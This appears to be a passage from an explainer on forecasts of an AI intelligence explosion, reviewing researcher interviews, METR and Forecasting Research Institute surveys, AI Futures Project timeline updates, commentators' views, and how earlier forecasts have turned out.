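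Calls for a general slowdown have so far changed oversight more than speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. No agreement on pace followed. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development. The scores of Anthropic's internal models kept rising through October.

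A pause would have a larger effect during an explosion. If AI progress were ten times as fast as now, stopping for two weeks would hold back as much progress as stopping for nearly five months would today. But companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice a problem and agree to stop, and any that stopped while a rival continued would fall behind ten times as fast.

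## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

How long companies and governments have to prepare depends on when an explosion might start, and informed people's estimates of that differ by decades. Their opinions are weak evidence, because most of them are judging the same experiments, models and company figures that everyone else can see, and nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions. People who have seen unpublished results offer stronger evidence.

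### Inside and outside the companies

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. One question was "Some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion. Do you expect this dynamic?" The interviewers defined an explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

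The study gives no single figure for how many found this plausible. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the 25 interviews contain doubts about explosive growth. Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen people distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested the following year failed at roughly this task.

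Company researchers work with unreleased models, and a former company researcher said that people inside had seen earlier arguments against fast progress proved wrong. But people who expect fast progress are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics see the models later, and one PhD student told the interviewers that anyone who talks about an explosion in academic circles risks looking like a crackpot. The groups' views could differ because of what they know or because of who joins them, and it isn't possible to tell which from 25 interviews.

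The sample also leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who agreed were presumably more interested than those who didn't. Seven of the 25 participants came from a search for papers on the subject, and ten from personal contacts and recommendations. Twenty called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the share might be much lower among AI researchers in general.

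The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is a joint position statement, not a survey. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, along with academics in computer science, economics, law and philosophy. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They give no probability for an explosion, but think the gains from newer AI systems are probably approaching the level needed to start one.

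They acknowledge that the data on diminishing returns are limited, the evidence on computing power is mixed, and the evidence on tasks that resist automation is indirect. They know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop. The estimates of *r* they cite are favourable but imprecise. For two of the three subfields of AI, the 90% range includes values below one, at which progress would slow down after full automation.

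The paper shows that senior people at rival companies will publicly endorse this position, but it doesn't show how common the position is, because people who disagree wouldn't sign. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who reached similar conclusions in earlier work for Forethought, are also co-authors, so the paper does not independently confirm that work. The co-authors employed by the companies benefit if people think their products are powerful. But the paper also recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report on their automated research and admit outside auditors. Those requirements would burden the companies, which suggests the paper is not just advertising.

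### What the forecasting panels were asked

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on other subjects. METR and FRI asked them how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The survey measured the advance in "effective compute", which combines more computing power with better algorithms. For example, if computing power doubles and algorithms need half as much of it for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

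The median expert gave this threefold speedup a 20% chance of happening by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. On the assumption that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts put the chance above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

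The deadline explains some of this caution. Progress would have to average three times the old pace over two years that end before 2029, meaning 2027 and 2028 at the latest, so an explosion in 2030 wouldn't count. The medians also come from only eight experts, so replacing a couple of them could have changed the result.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had tripled. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether faster AI progress would lead to such extreme changes in the rest of the world, rather than whether it will happen.

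The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed a much larger panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

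FRI's definition of AGI is one reason the dates are so late. The system has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. In every occupation that isn't mainly physical, it also has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks. A single occupation in which AI lags would delay the date. An AI system could take over AI research long before it was better than an excellent judge or psychotherapist.

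Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could therefore still expect a much earlier explosion confined to AI research. But an early explosion that soon spread to other kinds of work would probably bring AGI before 2050, so the median panelist probably doesn't expect that kind.

The wording of a survey question can shift researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but their median date for machines fully automating every occupation was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

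The forecasting website Metaculus also collects predictions of when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the site's definition of AGI for including robotics, which an automated AI researcher doesn't need, and for leaving out long projects and new scientific insights, which it does need. The site's forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI.

### The forecasts of November 2026

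The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which automated research leads to superhuman AI during 2027. The group forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, gave even odds that such a researcher would arrive before 2029.

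Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI alone had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026.

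They extended the new figures into the future in several ways:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| The recent trend in research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| The trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
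| The trend in how much faster employees say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on recent figures from one company. METR also thought the total speedup could be only 1.3. If so, AI's part would be about 1.24, close to the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues use for May in one version of their model, and the November figure would hardly have been a surprise. The group also campaigns for a pause in AI development, which gives it a reason to stress early dates, although it has moved its dates later when the evidence supported doing so.

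Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

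Patel cites METR's report and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a large part of his argument is about mathematics. Toby Ord points out that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without those abilities. The weakness matters a great deal to mathematicians, who care most about understanding, but AI companies mainly want methods that work, and a system that tirelessly tries combinations of known ideas could find many. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

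Patel is right that AI research can advance without much theory. But a computer can check a proof with certainty and little computation, while a new training method may need an expensive run before anyone knows whether it works. The transformer, his own example, does little for small networks, so an automated researcher that tried it early on one of them might have discarded it. Patel's change of mind is also not independent of the AI Futures forecast, since he thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay.

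Others who read the same evidence give later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He also thinks people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies reported how much they had sped up. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that nobody knows how fast self-improvement would go, and that it could stall for lack of computing power.

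Sceptics include Ramez Naam, who calculates that the feedback loop is still several times too weak for runaway progress, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is known for arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan made an exception for a break in that trend, such as recursive self-improvement, which he thinks people should take seriously.

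### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still several years away.

Recent panels have instead underestimated progress. FRI asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

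The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4 percentage points a year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within a year of the report. This fits the pattern of experts underestimating AI progress, though one early success doesn't make the forecast wrong.

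Forecasters can underestimate how well AI will do on tests without underestimating the chance of an explosion. Those in METR's pilot already expected AI to beat people on a set of day-long research tasks by 2027, but thought such a result would be weak evidence about whether progress would triple.

*AI 2027* has a mixed record. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic noted that by its authors' own scoring, AI was raising researchers' productivity by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted for that date. AI companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction and has since overtaken it. In November the group judged AI's effect on the pace of progress to be five months ahead of the scenario. Either that effect grew extraordinarily fast in 2026, or at least one of the two estimates of it was badly wrong.

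Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* finds that they moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress that year had not been unusually fast. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Dates that depend so much on the latest models will probably change again, and nobody can know in which direction.

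Murphy and colleagues calculate that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Finding the right expert would therefore still leave a lot of uncertainty.
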